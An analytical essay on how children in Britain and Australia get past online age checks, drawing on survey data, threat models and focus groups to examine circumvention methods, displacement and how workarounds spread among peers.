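# Safeguards whose protected users are also their main adversaries: what young people's circumvention shows about AI safety measures

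## Why the person being protected is also the attacker

Online services use safeguards such as age gates, content filters and teen modes to keep young people away from material, features or strangers that could harm them. An age gate requires some evidence of age before giving access, a content filter blocks or hides particular material, and a teen mode applies stricter settings for under-18s. Since July 2025 British law has required many services to run strong age checks, and since December 2025 Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The protected user, the person a safeguard is meant to keep from harm, is also the person most likely to attempt circumvention, which means using any method, including a false birth date, to get access that the safeguard should have denied.

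In *The Online Safety Act*, a study by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters of how families have fared under the law of that name, a mother in Britain described catching her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face. The check used age estimation, in which a model estimates a person's age from their face or another physical trait, and it put him at 15.

The story is one parent's account from a focus group. The AVP Association, the trade body for age-check companies, pointed out in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that drawn-on facial hair came up only in the focus groups, not in the accompanying survey. It also argued that a check which a drawing can fool is a poor deployment of a sound technology. This is a fair warning against treating the moustache as typical. But if the boy had typed in a false birth date instead, he would still have been both the person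 the check was meant to protect and the person attacking it.

### Who attacks, who defends and who loses

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what they want to protect, who might attack it and how, who defends it, and who bears the loss if the defence fails. With a bank vault, the bank protects money from thieves, and the bank or its insurer bears any loss. For the boy with the moustache, the roles overlap. The age check is meant to protect him from content and contacts unsuitable for a 12-year-old, but he is also the attacker. The platform defends him, often with a specialist age-check company that it pays, and a regulator backs them both. If the check fails, the boy bears most of the loss.

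The platform bears little of it unless the regulator steps in, and has gained a user. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) argues from a study of European adult sites that sites and their suppliers also want to keep down costs, friction and the number of customers who give up. They may therefore choose checks that satisfy an auditor but would not stop a motivated teenager.

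*Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), defines the adversary as a user outside the permitted age range, but it also describes the service provider as the adversary from the viewpoint of a minor trying to get in. Adults have reason to see the provider that way too, because it can wrongly shut them out or mishandle the identity data it collects.

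Adults also try to get round age checks. Lavermicocca and colleagues include in their threat model adults who may lawfully enter but don't want to show their face or passport, and resellers who sell accounts or proofs of age that have already passed. A defender often cannot tell minors, these adults and resellers apart. When Britain's child-safety duties took effect, daily use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location by routing the connection through another server, temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million people. The figure comes from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and is cited in BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government. It is unclear whether children or adults drove the rise.

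### What changes when the attacker is the protected user

When a platform bans a 13-year-old for giving a false birth date, it harms someone it is supposed to protect. She loses contact with her friends and may move to a service that protects her less. A bank that catches a thief can freeze his account, call the police and never deal with him again without undermining its purpose. The threat of a ban probably deters some children. In BMG's survey, 40% of the children who had got past a check said a permanent ban would deter them. But the threat stays credible only if the platform sometimes carries it out.

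Young people may also reject the rule itself. For *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with fifteen Australians aged 12 to 16 just after the under-16 account ban began. Most thought the ban unfair and ineffective, and many had got round it. Nansen and colleagues describe them as users with rights, who test and negotiate a system they think misjudges their lives. Fifteen volunteers cannot show how common that attitude is, but making a safeguard harder to get round does not persuade young people who hold it that the safeguard should exist.

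Some circumvention may do good. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (2026), a British research body, argued in a response to a government consultation that a safeguard which very determined young people can get past acts as a safety valve. Its examples are children who need help against a parent or relative who is harming them, and LGBTQ children whose parents cut them off from information and company. Bank security is different, because a bank has no reason to want any burglar to succeed. The argument has a gap, since the children who get past a safeguard aren't necessarily the ones with a good reason to. It still makes zero circumvention a doubtful target.

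The protected user also holds the device, has plenty of time, and can try again. Rescorla and colleagues explain that repeated attempts help because a face estimate varies a little each time, so a 15-year-old whose estimates average 17 will sometimes pass as 18. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real figure would be lower, because part of the error is systematic and a child who gets a low estimate once tends to get one every time. A service can limit retries, but only by keeping track of who failed. Most of those people are children, whose privacy is a greater concern than an outside attacker's would be.

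The attacker usually also has a legitimate reason to use the service. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish blocking, where a minor should not be on the service at all (a gambling site, say), from safer defaults, where a minor is an ordinary user who should get a gentler version of a social network, search engine or AI chatbot. According to Farrant's Euronews article on the Internet Matters survey, *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, the most common goals of circumvention were to reach a social platform the child was too young for, an online game and a messaging app. Young people also use circumvention tools for ordinary reasons. The young VPN users in BMG's survey cited privacy more often than access to age-restricted services. Unlike a bank guarding against burglars, a service can partly control how many attackers it has through the design of its safeguards.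 Rescorla and colleagues expect minors to have less incentive to circumvent a default that does not spoil the service for them.

Some parents help their children get past age checks. About a quarter (26%) told Internet Matters that they had let their child bypass one. One mother, who had helped with a game she knew, said "I was happy and confident that I was fine with him playing it". The AVP Association calls borrowed logins and parental help "collusion", the online equivalent of buying age-restricted goods for a minor. The comparison seems right for pornography but is less convincing for a game the mother knows, because parental controls exist to let her make that judgement. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) treat adult help as a limit on every method, since no check can stop an adult, whether or not they are a parent, from setting up a phone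 or account in their own name and then handing it over. They conclude that such routes, together with VPNs, limit how effective any age check can be.

A child who gets past an age check may lose more protections than they intended. Security engineers like to layer defences so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. On many services, however, a single recorded age governs several protections: which material the filter hides, who can send messages, whether the feed is personalised, and whether notifications arrive at night. A false age weakens or removes them all. The boy with the moustache would get the protections meant for a 15-year-old, and a child whom a check rates as 18 gets those meant for an adult, which are few or none. In BMG's survey, 51% of the children who had got past a check said they met harmful content afterwards. The bypass may not have caused this, since children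 who look for riskier material may be the same ones who bypass checks. The platform also records the child as older, so an audit of how its younger users are faring would leave out some of those most exposed to harm.

Copy protection is partly similar. Someone who buys a film needs a machine that can decode it, so the publisher has to give both the encrypted film and the key to a customer it does not trust. But the publisher bears the loss from copying, and it can sue. Measures that people adopt to restrain themselves are a closer match. A gambler who signs up to a casino's exclusion list is the person it protects, and he becomes its attacker when he later tries to get around it. But the list has authority over him because he chose it when he was thinking clearly, whereas adults chose the safeguard for the 12-year-old, who has no earlier decision of his own to be held to.

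### Kinds of safeguard

Nansen and colleagues compare the young Australians with the "phone phreaks" of the 1960s, who got free calls by imitating the tones that operators used. This worked because the tones travelled along the same line as the caller's voice. It died out in the 1980s, after digital switching moved the signals to a channel that callers could not reach. Age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, has a similar weakness wherever the user handles the evidence, which happens more with some methods than with others.

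| Method | Evidence | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | An age the user states, which nothing checks | The user |
| Age estimation | A face or another physical trait, from which a model estimates age | The user, who presents it to the camera or microphone |
| Age inference | An account's history and behaviour, from which a model estimates age | The user, but only gradually |
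| Age verification | A document, payment card or other trusted record | Whoever issued the record, though a user may borrow one |
| Parental control | An age or settings that a parent enters on the child's device | The parent |

OpenAI calls its version of age inference "age prediction". The AVP Association does not count self-declaration as age assurance, which may help explain why the industry and its critics quote different failure rates. Any method can produce both missed minors, who are under the age limit but treated as old enough, and wrongly restricted adults, who are treated as minors.

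Content filters block a web page, blur an image or withhold a chatbot's answer because of what it contains, rather than who the user is. A workaround is a method of circumvention that one person can describe to another. A jailbreak is a workaround that uses wording or context to get an AI model to produce output its rules forbid.

These safeguards use three kinds of design. Detection designs, such as face checks and content filters, try to identify minors or forbidden requests and block them. Friction designs make access slower, more expensive or less convenient, for instance by imposing a wait, but still possible. Trust-based designs depend on the protected user's cooperation, on honest disclosure, or on a parent or other trusted adult. Real systems mix these designs. For example, the Foundation for Information Policy Research favours a scheme in which websites label their content and a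 parent sets the child's age on the device, which then blocks whatever does not fit. This scheme combines detection with trust because the device relies on the parent for the child's age.

### Four measures of success

A count of failures at the gate is a poor guide to whether a safeguard protects anyone. Four measures together give a better one:

- The share who get past. The base of the percentage needs stating: 39% of all the children in BMG's survey had got past a check at least once, which is about three-quarters of those who had tried.
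- The harm that still reaches young people, by whatever path. Most of the harmful content that children reported to BMG turned up while they were scrolling, not searching.
- Displacement, which means blocked users moving to another service, often one with weaker protection.
- The cost to people who comply. This includes the privacy that adults give up, the wrongly restricted adults, and the young people who obey and lose something useful.

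Rescorla and colleagues use different criteria, which are baseline accuracy, resistance to circumvention, availability to eligible users, and privacy. Accuracy and resistance largely determine what share of people get past the safeguard, while availability and privacy are part of the burden of compliance. Nothing on their list corresponds to harm or displacement, because they assess whether the technology can do what lawmakers want, not whether the restriction is a good idea.

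How much the share of minors who get past an age check matters depends on the check's aim. Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may want only to reduce accidental or low-effort access, in which case a determined 16-year-old who gets in does not count as a failure. But they argue that adults lose privacy either way, and that a check that takes little effort to bypass may not justify that loss. Lueks and colleagues describe a similar worst case, in which minors get past easily and everyone else still hands over their data.

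The Foundation for Information Policy Research describes how a stricter gate might improve one measure while worsening another. Either kind of gate stops curious or accidental visitors. Persistent minors get past a looser gate to a site that broadly obeys the law and removes illegal material, but a stricter gate leads them to sites that ignore the law and carry far worse material, or to borrow a device from someone who can then see what they did on it and blackmail them.

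A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose that 1,000 minors arrive at an adult site that obeys the law, and that a child who uses it suffers one unit of harm, while a child who uses an unmoderated rival suffers three.

| | Weak gate | Strong gate |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 600 | 680 |
| Get past the gate | 360 | 80 |
| Move to the unmoderated site | 40 | 240 |
| Total harm, in units | 480 | 800 |

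The share of children who get past the gate falls from 36% to 8%, which a regulator would report as a success. But displacement rises from 4% to 24%, and total harm rises by two-thirds. The result depends on the fraction of newly blocked children who move elsewhere (here 200 of 280, or 71%) and how many times as harmful the other site is (here three). A stronger gate reduces harm only if the product of these two numbers is below one, and here it is about 2.1. If only a quarter of the newly blocked children moved, the stronger gate would increase total harm only if the other site were more than four times as harmful.

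The foundation offers its scenario as an argument and has measured neither quantity. Some children do move to services with weaker checks. In BMG's survey, 53% of children had at some time picked a service because it had no age check or an easy one. But those who chose a service with no check mostly wanted games and messaging apps, which may be no more dangerous than the services they avoided.

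## How many young people get past age checks, and how

In May 2026, 39% of British children aged 11 to 17 said they had got past an age check. In Australia, 42% of children aged 10 to 15 still had their own account on a restricted social media platform three months after the under-16 ban began. Only a small minority in either country said they had fooled a face scan or used someone else's ID. Most of the rest had given a false birth date, borrowed an account, or carried on because nobody asked their age.

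### What the rules require

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to keep them from pornography and from suicide, self-harm and eating-disorder material. A service that allows any of this material must check ages by a "highly effective" method. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), facial age estimates, photo ID and credit card checks can meet that standard, and asking users to state their age cannot. But the Act does not make a service set a minimum age, or use a strong check to enforce one it has chosen. For example, an 11-year-old who types a false birth date to join a social network for over-13s breaks the network's own rule. In June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-16s from certain social media services, and it expected the ban to take effect in spring 2027.

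Australian law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and those that don't risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, named ten platforms it thought the law covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, and advised them that a self-declared age was not enough on its own. Children and parents face no penalty. Children may still watch whatever a platform shows to people who are not logged in, so a 14-year-old watching YouTube as a guest is not circumventing anything.

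### How many British children get past a check

The 39% comes from a BMG Research survey of 2,299 children, conducted online in late May 2026. The sample consisted of 2,029 nationally representative children and 270 recent VPN users, whom BMG added to study separately. BMG weighted the results to keep the added VPN users from inflating the totals. It counted tick boxes and birth-date fields as age checks, as well as documents and face scans. On that broad definition, another 14% had tried to get past a check and failed, and 43% had never tried.

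Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 28% had got past an age check at least once, compared with 43% of 13- to 15-year-olds and the same share of 16- and 17-year-olds. Among those who had tried, about 64% of the youngest group had succeeded at least once, compared with about 80% of the oldest, although the older children had had more years to try.

Children can also avoid a check by choosing a different service. In BMG's survey, 53% of children had done so. Of all children surveyed, 37% had picked a website, app or game because it had no age check and 34% had picked one because its check was easy to get around, with some doing both. Adult content was a more common goal among those who looked for an easy check (30%) than among those who looked for none (21%). Some children may have been thinking of sites that didn't need a check, so these figures may overstate how many were avoiding a safeguard.

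Between 15 September and 1 October 2025, Internet Matters asked 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 about the previous two months only, and found a lower figure, 32%. Those two months began around mid-July, shortly before strong checks became compulsory on 25 July, so some children were probably remembering the old rules.

The two figures are only seven points apart, though a figure for "ever" should be well above one for two months. The small gap is more surprising because Internet Matters included younger children, who bypass checks less. Wording probably explains part of it. Internet Matters showed children a list of methods that included using someone else's login or device, whereas BMG first asked whether they had succeeded in "getting around age checks". A child who watches videos on her brother's account might say yes to the list but no to the general question. Many children may also bypass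 checks repeatedly, in which case most who have ever done so will have done so recently.

Both figures rest on children's own reports, often given just after a parent has handed them the device. Some children will have hidden a bypass, and others will have boasted of one. A smaller share of parents, 25%, told BMG that their child had got past a check.

The day after the government published BMG's results, Ofcom reported that "circumvention appears low", while warning that children may under-report it. Much of the disagreement is probably because Ofcom was assessing strong checks on whether a user is 18, while BMG's 39% includes 12-year-olds who ticked a box saying they were 13.

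### Accounts and use in Australia

For *Early days, early insights* (2026), the eSafety Commissioner surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 just before the ban and 1,021 of them again in March and April 2026. The results cover the 803 who were still under 16. Because the same children answered twice, the survey can show change in a way the British surveys cannot. However, it has no comparison group of children who were not subject to the law, and the Commissioner enforces the policy it is evaluating. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation and reviewed the report. The Commissioner scheduled further rounds for June and July 2026 and for the end of 2026 and 2027.

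The share of children who had their own account on a restricted platform and had used that platform in the past four weeks fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use with or without an account fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. YouTube lost the most account holders (from 33.2% to 23.3% of children), followed by TikTok (28.2% to 21.7%) and Snapchat (28.6% to 23.3%). The changes on Instagram and Facebook were too small to distinguish from chance.

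The eSafety Commissioner also tracked individual children. Of every 100 who had an account before the ban, roughly 71 still had one three months later. About 19 no longer had an account but still used the platforms, and only about 6 had stopped using them. The status of the rest is unclear. The 19 are the hardest to judge because some were watching as guests, which the law permits and one child described as "limited", while others were probably using a parent's, sibling's or friend's account. About a third of the original account holders said a platform had shut down at least one of their accounts because of the law, so a fair number must have kept a second account or opened a new one.

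A higher and more widely publicised figure comes from *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a study in the medical journal *The BMJ*. It found that more than 85% of the under-16s it followed had used a restricted platform in the past week, also three months into the ban. This figure measures use, so it is comparable to the Commissioner's 81.5%, not the 42.1%. The two are close, given that the youngest children were 12 in the BMJ study and 10 in the Commissioner's.

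Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 adolescents through their parents, partly with social media advertisements, and 408 answered the second time. Two-thirds lived in New South Wales. The researchers seem to have calculated the 85% from all the under-16s they recruited, including 26 who dropped out, so the share among those under-16s who answered was probably above 90%.

Their test of whether the ban had reduced use was less informative. They compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over, who should differ little except in whether the law applies to them. Only 49 on one side of the threshold and 38 on the other were close enough to it to be included in the comparison of daily use. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83, which is consistent with either a large reduction in daily use or a large increase. Daily use did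 fall from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over, which hints at some effect. The study is good evidence that most under-16s were still on the platforms, but weak evidence that the ban changed nothing. In an editorial that BMJ Group summarised, Amrit Kaur Purba added that widespread circumvention and low compliance make it hard to judge what the policy could achieve.

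Some reports have misstated these numbers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, wrote that two-thirds of under-age users had stayed online by declaring a false age or passing a selfie check, but the study's 66% is the share of under-16 users who had encountered an age check of any kind. A separate 85% figure comes from a YouGov survey of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 for the broadcaster 7NEWS. Greenhalgh, in *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban*, reports it as the share still using social media every day. Barnes and colleagues found that a lower share, 65% of 14- and 15-year-olds, used restricted platforms daily.

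Other sources also found that many young Australians still had access to social media after the ban. The American magazine Reason (2026) reported on a poll of Australians aged 12 to 15 by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British organisation that supports internet restrictions. Of those who had held accounts, 61% still had access to an active one. The equivalent figure from the Commissioner's survey is about 71%. Industry data in Reuters' *One-fifth of Australian teens still use TikTok, SnapChat after social media ban* (2026) showed that use of TikTok and Snapchat among 13- to 15-year-olds had fallen by February, but only to somewhat above 20%.

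### Few children had to beat a strong check

The eSafety Commissioner asked the children who still had accounts why they had them. They could give several reasons, and different ones for different platforms, so the percentages add up to about 150%. The right-hand column below shows each answer as an approximate share of all children aged 10 to 15.

| Reason for still holding an account | Of those with an account | Of all children, roughly |
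|---|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% | 21% |
| The account gave an age of 16 or above | 37.1% | 16% |
| The platform's age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | 8% |
| Another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | 5% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | 5% |
| Opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% | 4% |
| Used a VPN | 7.4% | 3% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% | 2% |
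| Appealed and got the account back | 2.5% | 1% |

The most common reason involves no deception. One parent said that her daughter's accounts stayed open even though they carried her real date of birth. The 18.2% whose age a platform got wrong may also simply have looked older than they were. Children whose accounts had a false age did not say when they had entered it, so some may have done so years earlier. A child who joined TikTok at 10 by claiming to be at least 13 could have reached a recorded age of 16 well before she turned 16, without changing her settings.

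YouTube had the largest share of children with accounts who said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (48.7%), and Facebook had the smallest (28.2%). Facebook was the only one of the five largest platforms where a recorded age of 16 or above was the leading reason, at 34.5%. Barnes and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among under-16s still on restricted platforms, 54% of the 12- and 13-year-olds and 68% of the 14- and 15-year-olds were using their own accounts. The younger group was more likely to use someone else's account (29% against 9%). Between 15% and 19% had a "fake account", the researchers' term for one with false age information.

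British children's methods seem similar, though the evidence is less direct. Of the children in BMG's survey who had got past a check, 63% had pretended to be someone old enough, 27% had used tools or settings that change a device's apparent location, and 22% had done something else. Among those who had pretended, 45% mentioned a false birth date, 11% a parent's or relative's ID, 5% someone else's ID, and 6% an altered image or disguise. These details come from an open question that many children declined to answer. Some false birth dates also appeared under "something else", so they can't be counted exactly from this survey.

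BMG concludes that most circumvention involved self-declaration. It did not ask which check each child had bypassed, so it based this conclusion partly on which checks they had encountered. Of the children who succeeded, 40% had never encountered a face scan, ID upload, card check or age-check app, so they are very unlikely to have bypassed one directly, although some may have avoided these checks by using a VPN. The other 60% had encountered at least one of these checks, but some of them may have bypassed only a tick box. The conclusion is likely to be right, but the survey does not establish how large the majority is.

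Internet Matters gives the split as a share of all children:

- false birth date, 13%
- someone else's login, 9%
- someone else's device, 8%
- VPN, 7%
- someone else's ID, 6%
- a photo used to pass a face check, 3%

The AVP Association finds this list reassuring. It does not count the 13% who gave a false birth date as a failure of age assurance, and it argues that the low figure for VPNs undercuts the most common criticism of age checks. It recommends that platforms install rigorous checks, limit retries and re-check existing accounts. Its members sell those checks, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation and in attributing as much circumvention as possible to causes other than failed checks.

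It is still right about self-declaration, but of the 32% of children who had bypassed a check, well over half (at least 19% of all children) did so without giving a false birth date. Many of their methods would still work against a better face scan. The association proposes repeat checks and monitoring for borrowed accounts, which might help but would mean checking everyone more often.

The three surveys give more similar figures for how many children have tried to deceive a strong check. About 5% of all children in BMG's survey, and about 5% in the Commissioner's, had used another person's ID, a borrowed or altered image, or a disguise. In Internet Matters' survey the figure is between 6% and 9%, depending on how many children used both an ID and a photo. These figures are rough, and few children had faced such checks. Only 45% of the children in BMG's survey had ever met a check stronger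 than self-declaration. As a share of that group, BMG's 5% becomes about 12%.

Low figures for elaborate workarounds therefore do not show that strong checks work. The eSafety Commissioner suggests that Australian children seldom used VPNs or other tricks because they seldom needed to. If platforms closed the easy routes, some children would give up and others would turn to harder methods, but we cannot tell from these surveys how many would do each. British pornography sites have added more checks than most services, and the easy way around them is often to visit a different site. Ofcom found that all of the ten most popular sites now check ages, but that almost half of the pornography services children visited did not.

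### VPNs

VPN use surged after Britain's new duties took effect in July 2025, but Ofcom's count of daily users, which BMG cites, had dropped back to 900,000 by November. The surveys mostly suggest that children had little to do with the surge.

*New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) reports on a survey that Internet Matters repeats with 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. Of those surveyed in October and November 2025, 8% had used a VPN in the past year, with no significant change over two years. The article also cites Childnet, another online-safety organisation, which found no spike in first-time use. However, the sample included only about 80 VPN users, so the survey could easily have missed a rise of two percentage points.

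The 8% also looks too low. Six months later, BMG found that 22% of children had used a VPN in the past three months, a much shorter period than the 8% covers. Age does not explain the gap, since among 11- and 12-year-olds BMG found 14% and Internet Matters found 5%. Ofcom's March 2026 survey was close to BMG's, finding that 25% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the past six months. Internet Matters' survey may miss many users because of its wording or its panel, but if it misses them consistently, it can still detect a large change.

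Adults probably account for most of the surge. If children had driven it, an unusual number should have started using VPNs in the summer of 2025. Of the VPN users in BMG's survey, 29% said they had started 7 to 12 months earlier, between about June and October 2025, and 25% said they had started in the six months since, which is a slight bump at most. However, children's memory for such dates is unreliable, and none of these surveys measured their VPN use in the week of the surge.

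Fewer children use a VPN to get past an age check than use one at all. In BMG's survey, 10% of all children had got past a check with tools or settings that change their apparent location, including 4% who had not previously said they had ever used a VPN. Internet Matters found that 7% had used a VPN to get past a check in a two-month period. Australia's 7.4% is not directly comparable because it is a share of the children who still held restricted accounts, and it comes to about 3% of all children. Barnes and colleagues found that 2% to 3% of the under-16s still using restricted platforms had used a VPN or a similar service.

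The difference between the countries makes sense. British adult sites ask for proof of age from visitors who appear to be in Britain, so a visitor who appears to be elsewhere may never see the check. An Australian teenager who has had an account for years has already given the platform plenty of evidence of where she lives, and half of the teenagers who kept their accounts had not faced a check anyway.

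Among British children, 56% of those who had used a VPN had got past an age check, compared with 33% of those who had never used one. VPN users were older, but that explains only part of the gap. Just 22% of them gave access to age-restricted sites as a reason for using a VPN, so the rest of the gap may be mostly because children who use VPNs differ in other ways, such as being more confident with technology or keener to reach restricted material by any method.

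### What children met afterwards, and where they went

Of the successful bypassers, 51% told BMG that they had come across harmful content afterwards, which amounts to 20% of all children. Among bypassers, the rate was 58% at ages 13 to 15, 48% at 16 and 17, and 38% at 11 and 12. It was 64% for those who had ever used a VPN and 43% for those who had not.

A harmful experience that follows getting past an age check may not result from it. A child who gave a false birth date to join a video app and later saw a violent clip in its feed might have seen the same clip on an account with their real birth date. For each kind of experience, BMG therefore also asked children who had had it in the past three months whether it had happened only after a bypass, both after a bypass and at other times, or not after one.

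| Experience | Only after a bypass | Both | Not after a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual content | 35% | 45% | 13% |
| Contact from an unknown adult | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Request for personal information | 27% | 42% | 26% |
| Violent content | 22% | 36% | 27% |
| Hateful content | 13% | 44% | 27% |

Age checks can prevent only the kinds of exposure that depend on getting past them, and the order of the rows in the table fits this. Services put sexual material behind an age gate more consistently than hateful posts, which children see in ordinary feeds whether or not they give a false age. Contact from strangers comes second, perhaps because a false age can also switch off limits on who may message a child. The groups are small (191 children for sexual content), and the percentages show which harms are associated with bypassing but can't establish how much harm a bypass causes.

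In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner looked for displacement and found small shifts alongside children's existing habits. The share of children using Pinterest, which the Commissioner had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using the photo-sharing app BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. But use of two restricted platforms also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4% for Reddit and from 0.2% to 1.1% for the streaming site Kick. Those two increases cannot reflect a move to services outside the ban, though children may have moved to restricted platforms they found easier to use.

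The largest change was in messaging. The share of children who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, while daily online gaming rose slightly from 26.4% to 29.0% and the use of AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly. Children did not report using social media any less often, so the extra messaging seems to have added to their social media use rather than replaced it. Barnes and colleagues also found that more adolescents reported spending more time on messaging apps (20% to 54%, depending on age group) than reported spending less (3% to 13%). Some of these adolescents were 16 or over and could lawfully keep their accounts, so the ban cannot have pushed all of them towards messaging.

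## How workarounds spread from one child to many

Most children who get past an age check learned how from someone else. BMG Research asked 823 of them where they had found out, and let them name several sources. Half named friends their own age, and 59% named friends of any age. Online media, such as videos and social media posts, came next at 33%, followed by family members at 25%. Only 21% said they had worked it out for themselves.

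A workaround usually starts with one child who finds a gap in the check, either by testing it deliberately or by accident. She tells a few friends, some of them try it, and those who succeed tell others. The workaround soon reaches children who would never have looked for one. The spread slows when everyone interested has heard about it, or stops when the company closes the gap, after which somebody starts testing again.

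How children learn to get past a check depends partly on what they want to reach. Those who did it to see adult content were more likely than others who had bypassed a check to have learned from older friends (26%) or online videos (28%), and only 14% had worked it out alone. In households with four or more children, 23% of those who had bypassed a check had learned from a brother or sister, compared with 11% overall. In the largest households, 54% of children had got past a check, compared with 35% of only children, though large families may also differ in other ways, such as how closely parents can supervise.

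BMG did not report the sources separately for each method. Children hardly need to be taught how to enter a false birth date, so a friend may often just be telling them that nobody checks it.

### What fifteen young Australians described

Focus groups that Nansen and colleagues held after Australia's under-16 social media ban show more of how workarounds spread. The researchers recruited through school newsletters and ran five groups of two to four young people, grouped by age, between December 2025 and February 2026. They asked participants how they understood the ban, what they did about it, which platforms they used afterwards and how it had affected their friendships. Participants also tried redesigning the rules, and several preferred graduated access to a ban.

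The researchers identified four themes in the transcripts: children learned how the checks worked by trying them, manipulated them, shared what they had learned, and imagined better rules. The first three match the steps by which a workaround spreads.

Much of what participants learned came from watching what platforms did. Participants said they were warned that their accounts would close, but nothing happened. A 15-year-old boy said everyone he knew who had lost a Snapchat account had it back in about three days. A 13-year-old girl had kept a spare account in case she lost her main one, and when she did, she didn't bother to recover it. Some had lied about their age years earlier, under the platforms' old over-13 rules, so they already knew a workaround when the ban began.

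Participants relied on friends, school conversations, online searches, social media feeds and rumour to learn about newer methods. One 15-year-old boy had heard from a friend and from strangers online that facial hair would fool a face check. He had turned this into a general rule, that "it automatically thinks they're an adult". Rumours like this are often unreliable. Face estimates vary, so a child who passes in disguise might have passed without it but will still credit the disguise. But a bad tip does little harm when a child can try again, and children who fail have less to tell others than children who succeed.

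Participants often laughed as they told these stories, including one involving a Santa beard. Nansen and colleagues argue that the humour helped them make sense of an opaque system by turning it into something they could play with using their own faces. Humour probably also helps the stories spread, which may be why disguises get so much attention even though few children use them.

Some children knew a workaround but did not use it. One girl had not tried the face check because she was unsure her parents would allow it, and another thought the rules existed for a reason. A 15-year-old boy thought parents had more power than the government because a parent can take away the iPad and delete the app.

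A sample of fifteen participants is enough to show that a practice exists and how it works, but it can easily miss a rare one. If 20% of all children did something, a random sample of fifteen would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 5% did, the chance would be only 54%. None of the fifteen participants said they had moved to an alternative platform, but even if 18% of all children had moved, about one in twenty random samples of this size would include none of them.

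The sample was also not random, and the participants were all middle-class and lived in cities. Nansen and colleagues acknowledge that a group can inhibit quieter members or press them to conform. Some of the stories were second-hand, about a friend or "someone", so several participants may have been repeating the same few successes.

### The chance that somebody finds a gap

Suppose each child has a 1% chance of finding a workaround alone, and 150 children are connected through school, sport and group chats. The chance that none of them finds one is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one does is about 78%. For *n* children who each have a chance *p*, the chance that at least one finds a workaround is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

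| Chance for each child | Class of 30 | Network of 150 | School of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 8% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row roughly matches BMG's survey for the easiest methods. If 39% of children have got past a check and 21% of those worked out how by themselves, about 8% of all children have found a workaround on their own. At that rate, nearly every class would have at least one such child. The upper rows are a better guide to harder checks, for which no survey has measured the rate.

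Cutting each child's chance of cracking a check from 1% to 0.1% gives real protection in a network of 150 children. It helps much less in a school of 1,000, and hardly at all once someone posts the method where children from thousands of schools will see it.

The formula assumes that children search independently, which they don't. Friends have similar phones, watch the same videos and have the same ideas, so discoveries will cluster in some networks, and the chance for a typical network will be lower than the table shows. Some discoverers will also keep quiet. If only half tell anyone, the chance that a workaround starts to circulate in the network of 150 falls from 78% to 53%.

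### Why some workarounds spread further than others

How far a workaround spreads depends on how many new users each user brings in. Suppose every child who succeeds tells five friends who have not heard of the method, and three of them want to try it. A trick that anybody can repeat with their own phone might work for 70% of the children who want to try it. Another method needs an older sibling to show their face each time, and perhaps only 25% of those children have a sibling who is old enough and willing.

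| | Reusable trick | Older sibling's face |
|---|---|---|
| Friends told by each user | 5 | 5 |
| Share who want to try | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those who succeed | 70% | 25% |
| New users for each user | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Total users after two rounds | About 8 | About 2 |
| Total users after five rounds | About 77 | About 3 |

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the last two columns does not depend on their exact values. The number of users grows until most friends have already heard of the workaround if each user brings in more than one other on average, and the chain dies out if each brings in fewer than one. Here, the chain that dies out reaches an average of four children, including the first.

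The speed of patching matters a great deal for the reusable trick, which can spread through a school in weeks and then stop working for everyone on the same day. If each round takes a week, a company that fixes the gap after two weeks has about 8 users to deal with, and one that takes five weeks has about 77. Speed makes almost no difference for the sibling's face, which spreads slowly and leaves little to fix. A 16-year-old boy told Nansen and colleagues that he had done the face scan for his little sister. The scan was of a real face belonging to someone old enough, so a more accurate model would have passed him too. Only a repeat check could catch this, so a borrowed face keeps working for years.

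Lack of skill also limits spread, but one skilled child can set up a workaround for several friends who could not manage alone. Of the British children who had used a VPN, 37% had set it up themselves and 41% had had help. Parents were the most common helpers overall. In households where no parent reported using a VPN, the most common helpers were friends, who had helped 48% of the children who got assistance.

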